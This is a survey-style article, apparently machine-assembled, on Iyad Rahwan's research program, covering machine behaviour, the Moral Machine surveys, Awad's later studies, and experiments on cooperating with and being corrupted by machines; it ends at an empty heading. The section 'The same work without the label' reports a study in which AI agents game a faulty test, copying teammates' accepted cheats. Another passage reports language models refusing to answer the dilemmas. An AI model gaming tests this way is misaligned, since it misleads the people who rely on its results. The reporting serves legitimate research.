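# Iyad Rahwan's students and collaborators and the spread of his research program

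## Rahwan's two research groups and the idea of machine behaviour

Iyad Rahwan is a computer scientist who studies what happens when people and AI systems act on one another. He has led two research groups. The first, Scalable Cooperation, started at the MIT Media Lab in 2015 and is no longer active. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Reimagining human cooperation in the age of social media and artificial intelligence*, people have long invented institutions, from tribes to democracies, that let them coordinate in larger numbers, and the group asked what social media and AI could add. In 2019 Rahwan moved to Berlin, where he founded the Center for Humans and Machines at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The center has a wider brief, which the World Economic Forum's profile *Iyad Rahwan* describes as trying to understand, anticipate and shape the disruptions that digital media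 and AI bring to the way people think, learn, work, cooperate and govern.

Seven collaborators matter most to what became of Rahwan's program. Only two of them, Edmond Awad and Morgan Frank, were in any sense his students, and both trained at MIT. The MIT Media Lab's list of past members records Manuel Cebrian and Nick Obradovich as research scientists there. Nils Köbis joined Rahwan in Berlin. Jean-François Bonnefon, of the Toulouse School of Economics, and Azim Shariff, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, co-authored work with Rahwan from their own universities.

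### The 2019 paper

The idea of machine behaviour, which connects this work, dates from an afternoon in October 2017, when Rahwan and Cebrian sat in Harvard Yard trying to describe the kind of research they did. Rahwan had been working on the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. He was also friends with Iain Couzin, who studies how animals behave in groups, and wondered why Couzin was not studying online bots. Rahwan tells the story in a 2019 Quanta Magazine interview, *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*. Some of the practical work came before the theory. Rahwan's web page, *Machine Behavior*, lists TuringBox, a platform for running experiments on AI systems, which he and his MIT colleagues presented in 2018.

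In *Machine behaviour* (2019), published in *Nature*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues set out the full proposal. The paper's 23 authors include Obradovich, Bonnefon, Shariff and Couzin, as well as an economist, political scientists, an anthropologist, roboticists, and researchers at Microsoft, Facebook and Google. The paper defines machine behaviour as the scientific study of the behavior of intelligent machines, and counts any algorithm that makes decisions as intelligent, whether simple or complex. Rahwan drew a sharper boundary in *Quanta Magazine*, saying he is interested in machines whose behavior nobody can wholly derive from their design. A washing machine is too predictable to count, but a crude program that reposts other people's messages may qualify because its effects depend on whom and what it encounters.

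The paper gives three reasons for a new field. First, algorithms are everywhere. They rank news, score borrowers, set prices, trade shares, direct police patrols and match couples. Second, they are opaque. A few lines of code can specify how a model learns, yet even its makers may not understand how the trained model works, and companies keep much of the important code and data secret. Third, their effects on society are hard to predict. A little political misinformation may have little effect when shown to a few people but a substantial one when it spreads through a social network.

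In 2019, the people who studied AI systems were mostly the people who built them, and they measured success on benchmarks, which are standard tests of a set task. Rahwan and colleagues criticize this arrangement, arguing that benchmarks help improve a system but are poorly suited to observing it. They want to use the tools of the behavioral sciences: randomized experiments, causal inference from observational data, and statistics on whole populations. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Rahwan imagines a carmaker whose self-driving cars kill far fewer passengers than its rivals' but twice as many pedestrians. Every car might pass its certification, but an economist who knew nothing about the engineering could still find the pattern.

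"Machine behaviour" organizes the field around four questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, the Dutch biologist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973 for founding ethology, the study of animal behavior. Tinbergen held that fully explaining a behavior means answering what mechanism produces it now, how the individual developed it, what function it serves, and how it evolved. The first two questions concern how the behavior comes about, and the last two concern why it exists. All four answers can be true at once. A bird, for example, sings because of its nerves and muscles, because it learned the song when young, because singing helps it to breed, and because of what its ancestors were like.

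A program that trades shares shows how the scheme applies to machines. Its mechanism may be a simple rule that triggers a purchase or sale, or a more elaborate calculation of which trade has the highest expected payoff. Its development is how it acquired that strategy. A programmer may have written the rule, but a program that learns by trial and error to increase long-term profit can develop peculiar short-term behavior from the market's reactions to its own earlier trades. Function concerns what the behavior does for the people who run the program, and hence why it persists. A profitable strategy spreads because developers take it to new employers and rivals work out how to copy it by watching it. Evolution is the history of earlier designs that shaped the program. According to the paper, old choices constrain new ones, and an algorithm may use certain features of the world only because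 they mattered in early successful applications. Applied to trading, this would mean that a program in use today could be using a signal that was useful to an earlier one but has since lost its value.

Rahwan and colleagues admit that the analogy with animals is weakest for evolution. Most animals inherit traits once, from two parents, whereas an algorithm has a designer with an aim in mind, and a software update can spread a change in one driverless car to millions of others. Patents and privacy laws restrict which of an algorithm's traits can spread, a constraint animals don't face. The meaning of "function" also changes, from success in breeding to success in use by companies, hospitals and governments.

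The paper then applies the four questions at three scales. At the smallest, researchers study individual machines, either one machine under different conditions or several machines under the same condition. The second scale is collectives of machines, which may behave in ways that no single member does. Trading programs, for example, respond to one another faster than any person can, and their interactions have produced flash crashes, sudden collapses in price that nobody intended. The largest scale is the hybrid human-machine system, in which people and algorithms shape each other. A shop's recommendation program influences what customers buy, then learns from those purchases what to recommend. The paper describes hybrid systems as among the hardest things to study and among the most important.

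This framework is a way of sorting questions. It predicts nothing, so no experiment could refute it, and its value depends on whether it leads researchers to ask questions they would otherwise have missed. "Machine behaviour" points to one such gap, stating that computer scientists had made good progress on mechanism and development but had paid less attention to function and evolution.

### Old fields and loose words

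An obvious objection is that others were already studying machine behaviour. Cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and feedback in animals and machines, had much the same aim. In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed classifying the behaviour of organisms and machines by a single method, relating inputs to outputs. Researchers in human-computer interaction have long tested how people interact with software, and those in science and technology studies have examined how machines and institutions shape one another.

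The 2019 paper deals with these predecessors unevenly. It opens with Herbert Simon's 1969 call for a science of the artificial, and it credits scholars in human-computer interaction, human factors research, science and technology studies, cognitive systems engineering and safety engineering with warning about the unintended consequences of AI. The main text does not mention cybernetics. The paper treats the fields that study technology's impact on society as neighboring fields, which get quantitative evidence from machine behaviour and provide questions and engineering practices in return. Scholars in those fields might fairly reply that they had been gathering their own evidence for decades.

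The paper says that society needs "a new interdisciplinary field", and the objection seems right against that claim of novelty. It has little force against the weaker claim that Rahwan and his colleagues also made. Rahwan told Quanta Magazine in the same year that they had not so much invented a field as labeled it, and *Studying the behavior of AI*, an MIT Media Lab post that accompanied the paper, describes the aim as uniting scattered scholars under one banner. Rahwan was frank about the label's purpose. He said that a name makes a subject legitimate, and that a paper signed by eminent people from several disciplines sends a signal.

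Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath, had a different worry, which Rahwan himself raised in the interview. She thought that speaking of machines as having agency takes responsibility away from the people behind them. Rahwan answered that behavior does not imply free will, since biologists study the behavior of ants and single cells. The paper similarly argues that an owner is responsible if their dog bites a passerby, but that it is still useful to study how dogs behave. This is a good defense of the word "behavior", but a weaker defense of how Rahwan talked at the time, because he speaks of "the rise of machines with agency" in the MIT Media Lab's post. A definition in a journal does not resolve Bryson's concern about how such language affects ideas of blame.

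"Machine behaviour" also describes a possible legal obstacle to such research. To study an online shop's pricing algorithm from outside, a researcher may need to create fake customers, which can breach the site's terms of service and perhaps the law. Alan Mislove, a co-author, was then a plaintiff in a lawsuit against a provision of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that hindered research on discrimination by algorithms.

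### Where the name and the questions went

The loosest way to use the paper's label is to cite the paper, and researchers were still doing so in late 2026, often in work on groups of AI agents (programs, now usually built on large language models, that carry out tasks with little supervision). *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) cites it alongside classic works on social influence and the growth of networks. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), which compares how people and AI agents choose a route, lists it first among its references. *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (2026) calls research on machine behavior "an important starting point" for asking whether populations of agents can form norms, divisions of labor or a collective memory.

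*MacBehaviour* (2024) makes stronger use of the term "machine behaviour" by adopting it as the name of its own subject. It presents a package in R, the statistical programming language, for running behavioral experiments on large language models. Its authors complain that the study of machine behaviour has no standard procedures, which makes results hard to compare, and they offer the software as a remedy. They also define machine behaviour more narrowly than the 2019 paper did, as recording a model's responses to structured stimuli, an approach inspired by psychology. The 2019 paper drew on field ecology at least as much as on laboratory psychology, and it put heavy emphasis on machines operating among people outside the laboratory.

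The subject is also taught to graduate students. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) for the graduate course at their university, has a chapter on studying the behavior of language models that act as agents. The chapter covers politeness, strategic games, reasoning about other minds, and moral judgment. Later chapters cover systems of several models and simulated societies, an order that roughly matches the path from single machines to collectives that Rahwan and his co-authors laid out.

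The label "machine behaviour" has had an institutional home in Berlin, at a center with a different name. According to the Max Planck Society's page on the *Max Planck Institute for Human Development*, Köbis and Rahwan wrote a 2021 research report called "The science of machine behaviour", which reviewed the evidence that AI systems can corrupt people's morals. Rahwan now lists some rather different work under the same heading. Two of the 2026 papers on his list concern problems that language models cause for behavioral science. One deals with their contamination of online studies, and the other offers a checklist for reporting how researchers used the models.

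The four questions have had less visible influence than the name, but *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies them to interpretability, the attempt to find out what goes on inside a neural network. It uses Tinbergen's questions as the 2019 paper had adapted them, where "mechanism" refers to the internal process that causes a behavior and "function" refers to the purpose the machine serves or the consequence it brings. The paper suggests observing what deployed models commonly do to decide which behaviors are worth explaining through their internal processes. This use of the framework is slightly unexpected, since Rahwan had said he liked the word "behavior" for its stress on what can be observed.

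Using Tinbergen's questions is not a reliable sign of Rahwan's influence, however, because anyone who looks to animal research for help with AI is likely to come across Tinbergen. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026), for example, reaches the questions through the history of ethology, from Darwin to Konrad Lorenz to Frans de Waal.

### The same work without the label

Some of the research closest to the 2019 proposal does not mention it. One example is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). Sumer Vaid, of Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to test whether cheating spreads among them. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and an explicit rule against cheating on the tests. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents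 in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Further experiments changed one factor at a time, as in social psychology. Agents copied the same cheat less often when the record marked it as rejected, though most still copied it. In networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbors, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

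In Rahwan's terms, this is collective machine behaviour, and Vaid also takes up two of Tinbergen's questions, mechanism and development, without calling them that. To study mechanism, Vaid measured activity inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0 stood for working alone and 1 for explicit permission to cheat. The activity scored 0.49 when the model saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without labels. The error margins overlap, so the comparison is only suggestive. For development, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those whose first problem came with an empty record. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. The experiments were narrow, since every task was a programming problem with a single bad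 test and about four-fifths of the agents ran on one model.

The article never cites the 2019 paper. It takes its theory from research on human conformity by Solomon Asch, Robert Cialdini and others, and its problem from AI safety, where "reward hacking" means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Rahwan and his co-authors argued that the study of machines needed behavioral scientists, and Vaid, a researcher at a business school, can be seen as doing what they asked for. But Vaid evidently did not need their paper to get there. Both views seem right as far as they go, and counting citations would not settle which is better.

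### Rival names

Other labels compete with "machine behaviour", though some are compatible with it. *Machine Psychology* (2023) proposes studying language models with the methods of psychology and cites the 2019 paper. *MacBehaviour* treats the two labels as complementary, citing Rahwan for the call to study machine behaviour and Thilo Hagendorff for the psychological approach. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) adds a third label and the motto "measure first". It says the main concern has moved from what a system can do to how it behaves across contexts and over time, which is very close to Rahwan's position in 2019.

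These names suit single machines best. On groups of machines, *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) observes that early research looked at language models in isolation or in conversation with people, and that studies of models interacting with each other came later. In *A new sociology of humans and machines*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) discuss hybrid systems. Their premise is that nobody can deduce the outcome in a network of people and machines from the behavior of either alone. This is a fair criticism of the term "machine behaviour", which names only the machines, but it is less fair to the 2019 paper, which treated hybrid systems as a separate scale of study. Niccolo Pescetelli, one of the article's four authors, was a postdoctoral researcher in Rahwan's Scalable Cooperation group. The article has 33 citations in Scopus.

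The term "machine culture" comes from Rahwan and his collaborators, including Richard McElreath and Joel Leibo, who used it as the title of a 2023 paper on culture that machines transmit or generate. McElreath also co-wrote the 2019 paper, which contained an early version of the idea that people and machines may learn from one another, and that this feedback could change how knowledge accumulates across generations.

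Rahwan now describes his research program in terms close to "AI behavioural science". He sat on the panel that wrote the 2026 report of AI100, a study of the state of AI that appears every five years, and gave the Max Planck Society an interview about it in November. In hpd's German text, *„KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden“* (2026), he recalls the 2019 paper and says the world needs a new behavioural science that brings the behaviour of machines into the study of human behaviour.

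### Rahwan on the risks of AI

Rahwan's best-known statement about extreme risk is a theorem he published in 2021 with Cebrian and four others, in "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained". The paper proves that no checker can decide, for every program, whether running it would harm people. If such a checker existed, one could give it a program that carries out an arbitrary computation and does harm only if the computation finishes. The checker's answer would show whether the computation finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case. The paper's proof doesn't rule out checkers that work on many programs, or on programs of a restricted kind, which are the ones an engineer would try to build.

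The National's *AI can change the world, but humans must remain 'in charge'* (2025) reports that Rahwan compared rules for AI to the seat belts and speed limits that made cars safer, and called for strict protections to keep people in control.

In the November 2026 interview, Rahwan said that people may be underestimating how much AI will change human culture. He left open how it will affect our ability to forget and the way new knowledge arises. The English version, the Max Planck Society's *AI has become a major force shaping our world* (2026), lists the growing concentration of AI power among the subjects he takes up. He remains optimistic that AI can speed up scientific discovery.

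## Surveys on moral choices by machines: Awad, Bonnefon and Shariff

Before machine behaviour had a name, Rahwan, Bonnefon and Shariff had begun surveying people about how a self-driving car should act in a crash that will kill someone. They studied public opinion about machines, and those opinions turned out to be hard to build into a car.

### Other people's cars

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) reported six online surveys of a total of 1,928 U.S. residents. *Science* published the paper in 2016. In the first survey, 76 percent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23 percent approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian.

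Participants answered differently when asked about buying a car. In one survey, they imagined riding with another person, in some cases a family member, and rated their likelihood of buying different cars on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice both of them to save more people. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They gave a program that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves.

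This is a social dilemma because most people agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimized deaths, yet each buyer has a reason to prefer a car that protects its own passengers. Governments often solve such problems by law, so Bonnefon and colleagues also asked about regulation. Average support for a law requiring cars to sacrifice passengers to minimize deaths was below the midpoint of the scale, and the median likelihood of buying fell from 59 for an unregulated car to 21 for a regulated one.

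The authors feared that a mandate could lead to more deaths because they expected self-driving cars to prevent most accidents, up to 90 percent by one estimate they cite. To use invented figures, suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and self-driving cars would prevent 900 of them if everybody used one. Each tenth of drivers who switched would save about 90 lives a year. A law that makes cars sacrifice their passengers might save five more people in the rare crashes where it applies. If the law also kept a tenth of drivers in their old cars, the roughly 90 additional deaths would far outnumber the five lives saved.

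The argument depends on people doing what they said in the survey they would do. Nobody could buy such a car in 2015, and the authors warned that the gap between 59 and 21 reflected opinion at the start of a public debate and might not last.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine website went online in June 2016. Rahwan's old MIT web page credits his students Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza with building it. The site varied nine features of an accident, while an ordinary survey can vary only two or three at a time. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analyzed 39.61 million decisions by 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories.

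A visitor saw two pictures of the same unavoidable accident. In one the car stayed on course and in the other it swerved, and each outcome killed a different group of one to five characters. The visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. After 13 choices, the website showed a summary of how the visitor's priorities compared with other people's, which the visitor could share on social networks.

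Six of the nine attributes described the characters: their species (human or pet), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. Each session had two dilemmas on each of these, plus one entirely random dilemma. The other three attributes, which varied at random throughout, were whether sparing a group required the car to swerve, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

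The authors estimated the effect of each attribute from visitors' clicks using conjoint analysis, a statistical method for studying choices between options that differ in several ways at once. They took the probability that visitors spare characters with a given attribute and subtracted the probability that they spare characters with the opposite one, averaging over everything else that varied. The result is called the "average marginal component effect".

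In an invented set of 200 choices between a young group and an elderly group, the elderly are in the car's path in 100. Visitors spare the young in 78 of these by letting the car go straight on. In the other 100, the young are in its path, and visitors spare them in 70 by making the car swerve. The young survive in 148 cases, or 74 percent, and the elderly in 26 percent, so the effect of age is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. The same choices also give the effect of staying on course. Visitors let the car go straight on 78 times in the first half and 30 times in the second, which is 54 percent of all choices against 46 percent for swerving, an effect of 0.08. Random placement makes it possible to separate the two effects. If the elderly had always been in the car's path, nobody could tell a preference for the young from a reluctance to swerve.

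Visitors spared the young about three times in four, an effect size of 0.49. Age was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Visitors also favored women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly. In a ranking of individual characters, babies in strollers came first and criminals came below dogs.

Awad and his co-authors then grouped the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one contains Latin America together with France and some territories with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in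 the Southern cluster also had a strong preference for women and a weaker preference for humans over pets. Visitors from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and visitors from more unequal countries made a bigger distinction between people of high and low status.

These visitors were self-selected. Among those who gave their details, 27 percent were women, and most were college-educated and in their 20s or 30s. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the US population on gender, age, income and education, and the order and direction of the effects hardly changed. They also noted that the clusters resemble cultural groupings other researchers had found using different methods. Both checks are reassuring about the broad pattern, but reweighting cannot correct for whatever draws people to a website about car crashes, and some national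 figures are based on just over 100 people. Awad and colleagues told policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive.

### Three objections

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the Moral Machine website never let visitors say that a car should ignore who people are. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the US and Britain either to forced choices like the website's or to a version that also let them choose to treat both groups equally. Among those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent saved the women. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9 percent chose it for gender and about 80 percent for age. The forced-choice group closely reproduced the Moral Machine's results, so the difference comes from the question rather than the sample. Bigman and Gray add that a forced choice between Black and white pedestrians might reveal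 racial bias, but that this would not mean people want cars to discriminate by race.

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and his co-authors criticized the wording of the answer options. The first two were worded as killing one group to save another, and the third only as treating lives equally, although a car that follows it still kills somebody. Bigman and Gray had used less flattering wording for the equality option in a second study, where support for it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but 92.6 percent still wanted cars to disregard gender.

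The reply also included unpublished data from the website. After making their 13 choices, 585,531 visitors had used sliders to set how much each attribute should count, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The most common setting was equal treatment for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age, species, number of lives or obeying the law. This evidence is useful, but each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers toward those choices.

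Another argument in the reply is weaker. Awad and his co-authors write that people who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it when choosing, and that the effect of age would have vanished if millions had done so. It would have vanished only if nearly everyone had done so. An effect of 0.49 would also appear if 49 percent of visitors always spared the young and the other 51 percent ignored age. The two teams more or less agree that people want equality across gender, fitness and status. They still disagree about age, which matters for policy because a German government commission had ruled out any distinction by personal features in 2017.

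A second common complaint is that such accidents almost never happen. Awad and colleagues answer that nobody knows how often they happen, since drivers who die can't report a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. They add that society needs a rule however rare the case. Shariff gave Inside Science a better answer, which he called the "statistical trolley problem". A car's position on the road poses no visible dilemma on any one trip, but over millions or billions of such situations it determines whether more cyclists or more passengers die. This argument justifies asking how to share out risk in general. It gives less support to the Moral Machine's particular questions, because the website showed certain deaths, and a car's position on the road has little to do with anyone's social status.

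The last objection is that a majority can be wrong. The authors accept this, and say that policymakers need not let cars favor children just because the public does. They defend asking the public on practical grounds, since people who reject the rules will not buy the cars or tolerate them on the road, and a government that gives children no special status should be ready for a backlash when a car kills one. They are less careful near the end of the paper, where they look forward to machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences". In an earlier manuscript, Awad and colleagues hoped more modestly that the experiment would prompt governments to hold inclusive public consultations. They also warned that opinions may change once real cars have killed identifiable people.

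### Putting the dilemmas to language models

Researchers now use the Moral Machine's dilemmas, first used to survey people, to study the behaviour of LLMs. In the largest such test, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), Kazuhiro Takemoto of the Kyushu Institute of Technology gave up to 10,000 dilemmas to each of 75 versions of various models, computed the nine effects for each, and measured their distance from the human ones. Larger models came closer to people, but a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by only about 21 percent, and size accounted for half of the variation. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, especially small ones.

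Takemoto presents this as the growth of a capacity for moral judgment, but it is safer to call it growing resemblance to an average drawn from the same self-selected visitors as before. Van Duijn and colleagues, citing earlier work by Takemoto, note that models tend to turn graded human preferences into almost deterministic ones. A model that spares the young every time sides with the human majority in every case, yet its age effect on this measure is 1, about twice the human figure.

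An average over the whole world also hides differences between countries. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes a test called MultiTP, which put the dilemmas to 19 models in 107 languages and found only weak agreement with most countries' preferences. The paper uses the Moral Machine's national results to score its own method for adapting a model to a country without retraining it. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) moves further from the original setting by adapting three of the attributes to robots that must decide whom to serve when there is not enough for everyone. The data may not carry over to this setting, because a person who would have a car spare a child may not think that a robot should serve the child first.

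*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that, in initial testing, language models frequently refused to engage with the dilemmas because of built-in safety mechanisms. Bigman and Gray's objection applies here too, since a test that allows only two choices cannot count a refusal as an answer.

### Awad's later studies

Awad is now a senior lecturer in economics at the University of Exeter. He also came to Oxford on a secondment that ran to May 2025, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute, a center for practical ethics. The institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) lists him as a hosted fellow.

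Two of his earlier projects looked at judgments that the Moral Machine left out, the first of which was blame. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad and his colleagues told participants about fatal accidents in cars where a person and a machine share control and either can override the other. When both had made a mistake, participants consistently blamed the machine less than the human. If juries think the same way, lawsuits will put too little pressure on the makers of faulty driving software, which is an argument for setting safety standards in advance.

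The second was rule-breaking. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) studied when people find it acceptable to cut in line. A diabetic customer in a deli might urgently need sugar, or a traveler's plane might leave in 20 minutes. The scenarios varied how long the person would delay everyone else, how much waiting would harm that person, and whether the person wanted the main service the line was for. No simple rule, such as letting people through if they don't want the main service, explained the answers of the 403 participants. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) later used the same scenarios to test language models.

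In 2025 Awad and colleagues at Oxford, Exeter and the National University of Singapore applied the Moral Machine's format to subjects other than machines. The University of Oxford's *New Citizen Science project explores ethical dilemmas in embryo selection* introduces Tinker Tots, a website where visitors choose between hypothetical embryos with different chances of traits such as heart disease, schizophrenia or musical talent. The University of Oxford's *Last Haven* describes a second website, on conflicts between endangered species and human needs. One dilemma sets the last habitat of tigers against a lucrative farming project. *Public Views on Conservation-Development Trade-offs*, a preprint by Awad, Chen and colleagues (July 2025), addresses the same subject.

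Awad's main result on embryos comes from a separate study, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. The study avoids some of the Moral Machine's weaknesses. Its 1,467 American participants matched the national population on set quotas, and the journal accepted the design before the team collected any data. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*, half the participants said which attributes they would test for, and the other half saw test results and chose between embryos.

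| Attribute | Would test for it | Drop in chance of choosing an embryo at above-average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

Participants were more interested in testing for heart disease and vision impairment, taken together, than for low IQ and antisocial behaviour. But those who saw the test results avoided a risk of low IQ or antisocial behaviour almost as much as a risk of heart disease. The results were similar in a sample of 623 adults in China. Awad calls choosing not to look deliberate ignorance and says it is not the same as not caring.

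Bigman and Gray's work suggests another reading, in which a general question lets people express the principle they want to live by, but a choice between two embryos, like a choice between two pedestrians, leaves them no way to act on it. The study cannot show which answer should guide the law. The choices were also hypothetical and made genetic prediction look far more reliable than it is for traits such as intelligence.

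### From cars to imagined technologies

Bonnefon brought the car research to policymakers as chair of the European Commission expert group that in 2020 published 20 recommendations on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. Shariff turned to privacy and co-wrote "The privacy mismatch", a 2021 article on why people's intuitions about privacy serve them badly online.

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon worked together again on *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), which calls on behavioral scientists to run controlled experiments on technologies that do not exist yet. Their reason is that a government can regulate a technology most easily when it is new, but also knows least about its effects then, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. One way to deal with this is to keep rules flexible. The three want to make a second way possible, which is to simulate the technology early,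 put people in the simulation, and measure what they do under different rules.

The simulation can be a written description, a picture, virtual reality or a staged encounter. In one earlier experiment, participants took orders from a robot boss whose decisions came from a hidden experimenter. The authors acknowledge that people may misjudge how they would react, and that society may change in the meantime, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made care robots more acceptable. The technology may also turn out differently than expected. Twenty years ago, researchers asked the public about using nanotechnology to enhance the mind, but nanotechnology did not develop that way.

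To limit these risks, Rahwan and colleagues recommend studying technologies that exist at least as small prototypes and whose effects appear quickly and change society moderately. They suggest dividing AI into narrower uses, such as self-driving or medical triage, because experiments on civilization-changing scenarios are hard to design. The advice is sensible, but researchers who follow it will learn little from the method about AI's largest risks.

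The authors count their own car surveys as an early example and say that such work has informed policy recommendations and later legislation. They also admit that this influence is hard to trace, because companies and sometimes policymakers do not reveal how they use behavioral research. The surveys could plausibly have influenced policy through Bonnefon's role in Brussels, but that role does not show which recommendations they changed.

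The 2016 study has had mixed success as a forecast. By 2024 Waymo was running driverless taxis in San Francisco, but in 2025 Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan wrote that fully autonomous cars were still not for sale. The surveys had asked people what cars they would buy. A taxi passenger buys a ride, and the company that owns the car decides how to program it, so a mandate would no longer put off buyers as the three researchers had feared. It could still put off passengers, which the surveys did not measure.

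As with machine behaviour in 2019, the authors say they are trying to unite scattered researchers rather than invent a field. Rahwan adds in *Science Fiction Science* that the project aims to promote the method to funders and policymakers. The Berlin center has made it a guiding concept. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Science Fiction Science* page lists among its key references the Moral Machine and the experiments on dishonesty that Bonnefon and Rahwan supervised, with Köbis as a lead author.

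## Experiments on cheating and cooperation with machines: Köbis and colleagues

The studies of self-driving cars found that people can praise a car in a survey and still refuse to buy it. Experiments narrow this gap between what people say and what they do by paying participants according to their actions. Rahwan's collaborators first used such experiments to learn whether people and machines can cooperate. Nils Köbis, a psychologist who had previously researched corruption, then used them to learn whether machines help people cheat.

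### Repeated games with a machine partner

In *Cooperating with Machines* (2017), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, including Rahwan, Bonnefon, Cebrian and Shariff, set out to build an algorithm that could cooperate with people in games where the two players' interests partly conflict. They used repeated games, in which the same two players face the same choice many times. In the best-known one, the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more in any single round by betraying the other, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they betray each other.

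The team first compared 25 existing algorithms in simulation. Only one, called S++, ranked near the top on every measure. It did less well with people. In one user study, people paired with S++ reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30 percent of rounds, though pairs of people did no better.

Crandall and his co-authors suspected that S++ lacked a way to communicate, so they gave it the ability to send and interpret messages and named the result S# ("S sharp"). Before a game starts, S# computes a set of possible strategies. It then rules out those that cannot reach its target payoff or that conflict with its partner's latest proposal. It picks one of the rest, follows it for several rounds while sending messages consistent with it, and then adjusts its target based on the payoff it received.

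In the final study, 66 volunteers played three games on a computer, including the prisoner's dilemma, without being told who or what their partner was. Some could send messages chosen from a list of 19 at the start of each round. The messages were not binding, but they doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many participants could not tell S# from a human, although S# sent more threats and people sent more praise.

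Two copies of S# cooperated more than any pair that included a person. People often broke off cooperation that was going well, usually leaving themselves worse off, and many broke promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well as machine pairs if people had kept their word and stayed loyal. This estimate relies on the strong assumption that nothing else about the players' behavior would have changed.

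The screen hid the partner's identity, so the study did not test whether people would cooperate as readily with a partner they knew to be a machine. Experiments with pairs have usually found that people cooperate less with machines. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, expected the same in groups but did not find it. They put 236 participants in groups of three people and one simple program, which the screen labeled either as a human or as an AI. In each of ten rounds, players could put up to 100 tokens into a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and split four ways. Each token in the pot returned 0.375 tokens to the person who gave it and 1.5 to the group as a whole. The label changed contributions by less than five tokens, if at all. People responded to what the group had given in the previous round, but they saw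 only the total, so they could not have singled out the AI for blame or reward.

### Four ways for a machine to corrupt people

Köbis earned a doctorate in social psychology in Amsterdam, co-founded a network of corruption researchers and co-hosted a podcast on fighting corruption, according to RC Trust's *Portrait of Nils Köbis*. In 2021, while at the Berlin center, he published a review with Bonnefon and Rahwan of how AI might lead people to break ethical rules. They distinguished four roles that AI can play. It can be a role model, as when traders imitate a program's manipulative strategy, or an adviser that recommends something harmful. It can also be a partner, as when a student and a text generator produce a fake essay together, or a delegate that carries out the unethical act on a person's behalf.

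The three thought, from the evidence available at the time, that machtines corrupt people less than humans do when acting as role models, and about equally when acting as advisers. They acknowledged that they had little evidence about machines as partners. Machines acting as delegates seemed the most dangerous, because a person can set a goal, leave the method to a program that nobody fully understands, and never face the victim. They also held that designers and users remain responsible for what an AI does, which partly answers Joanna Bryson's worry about describing machines as agents.

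### Dice and bad advice

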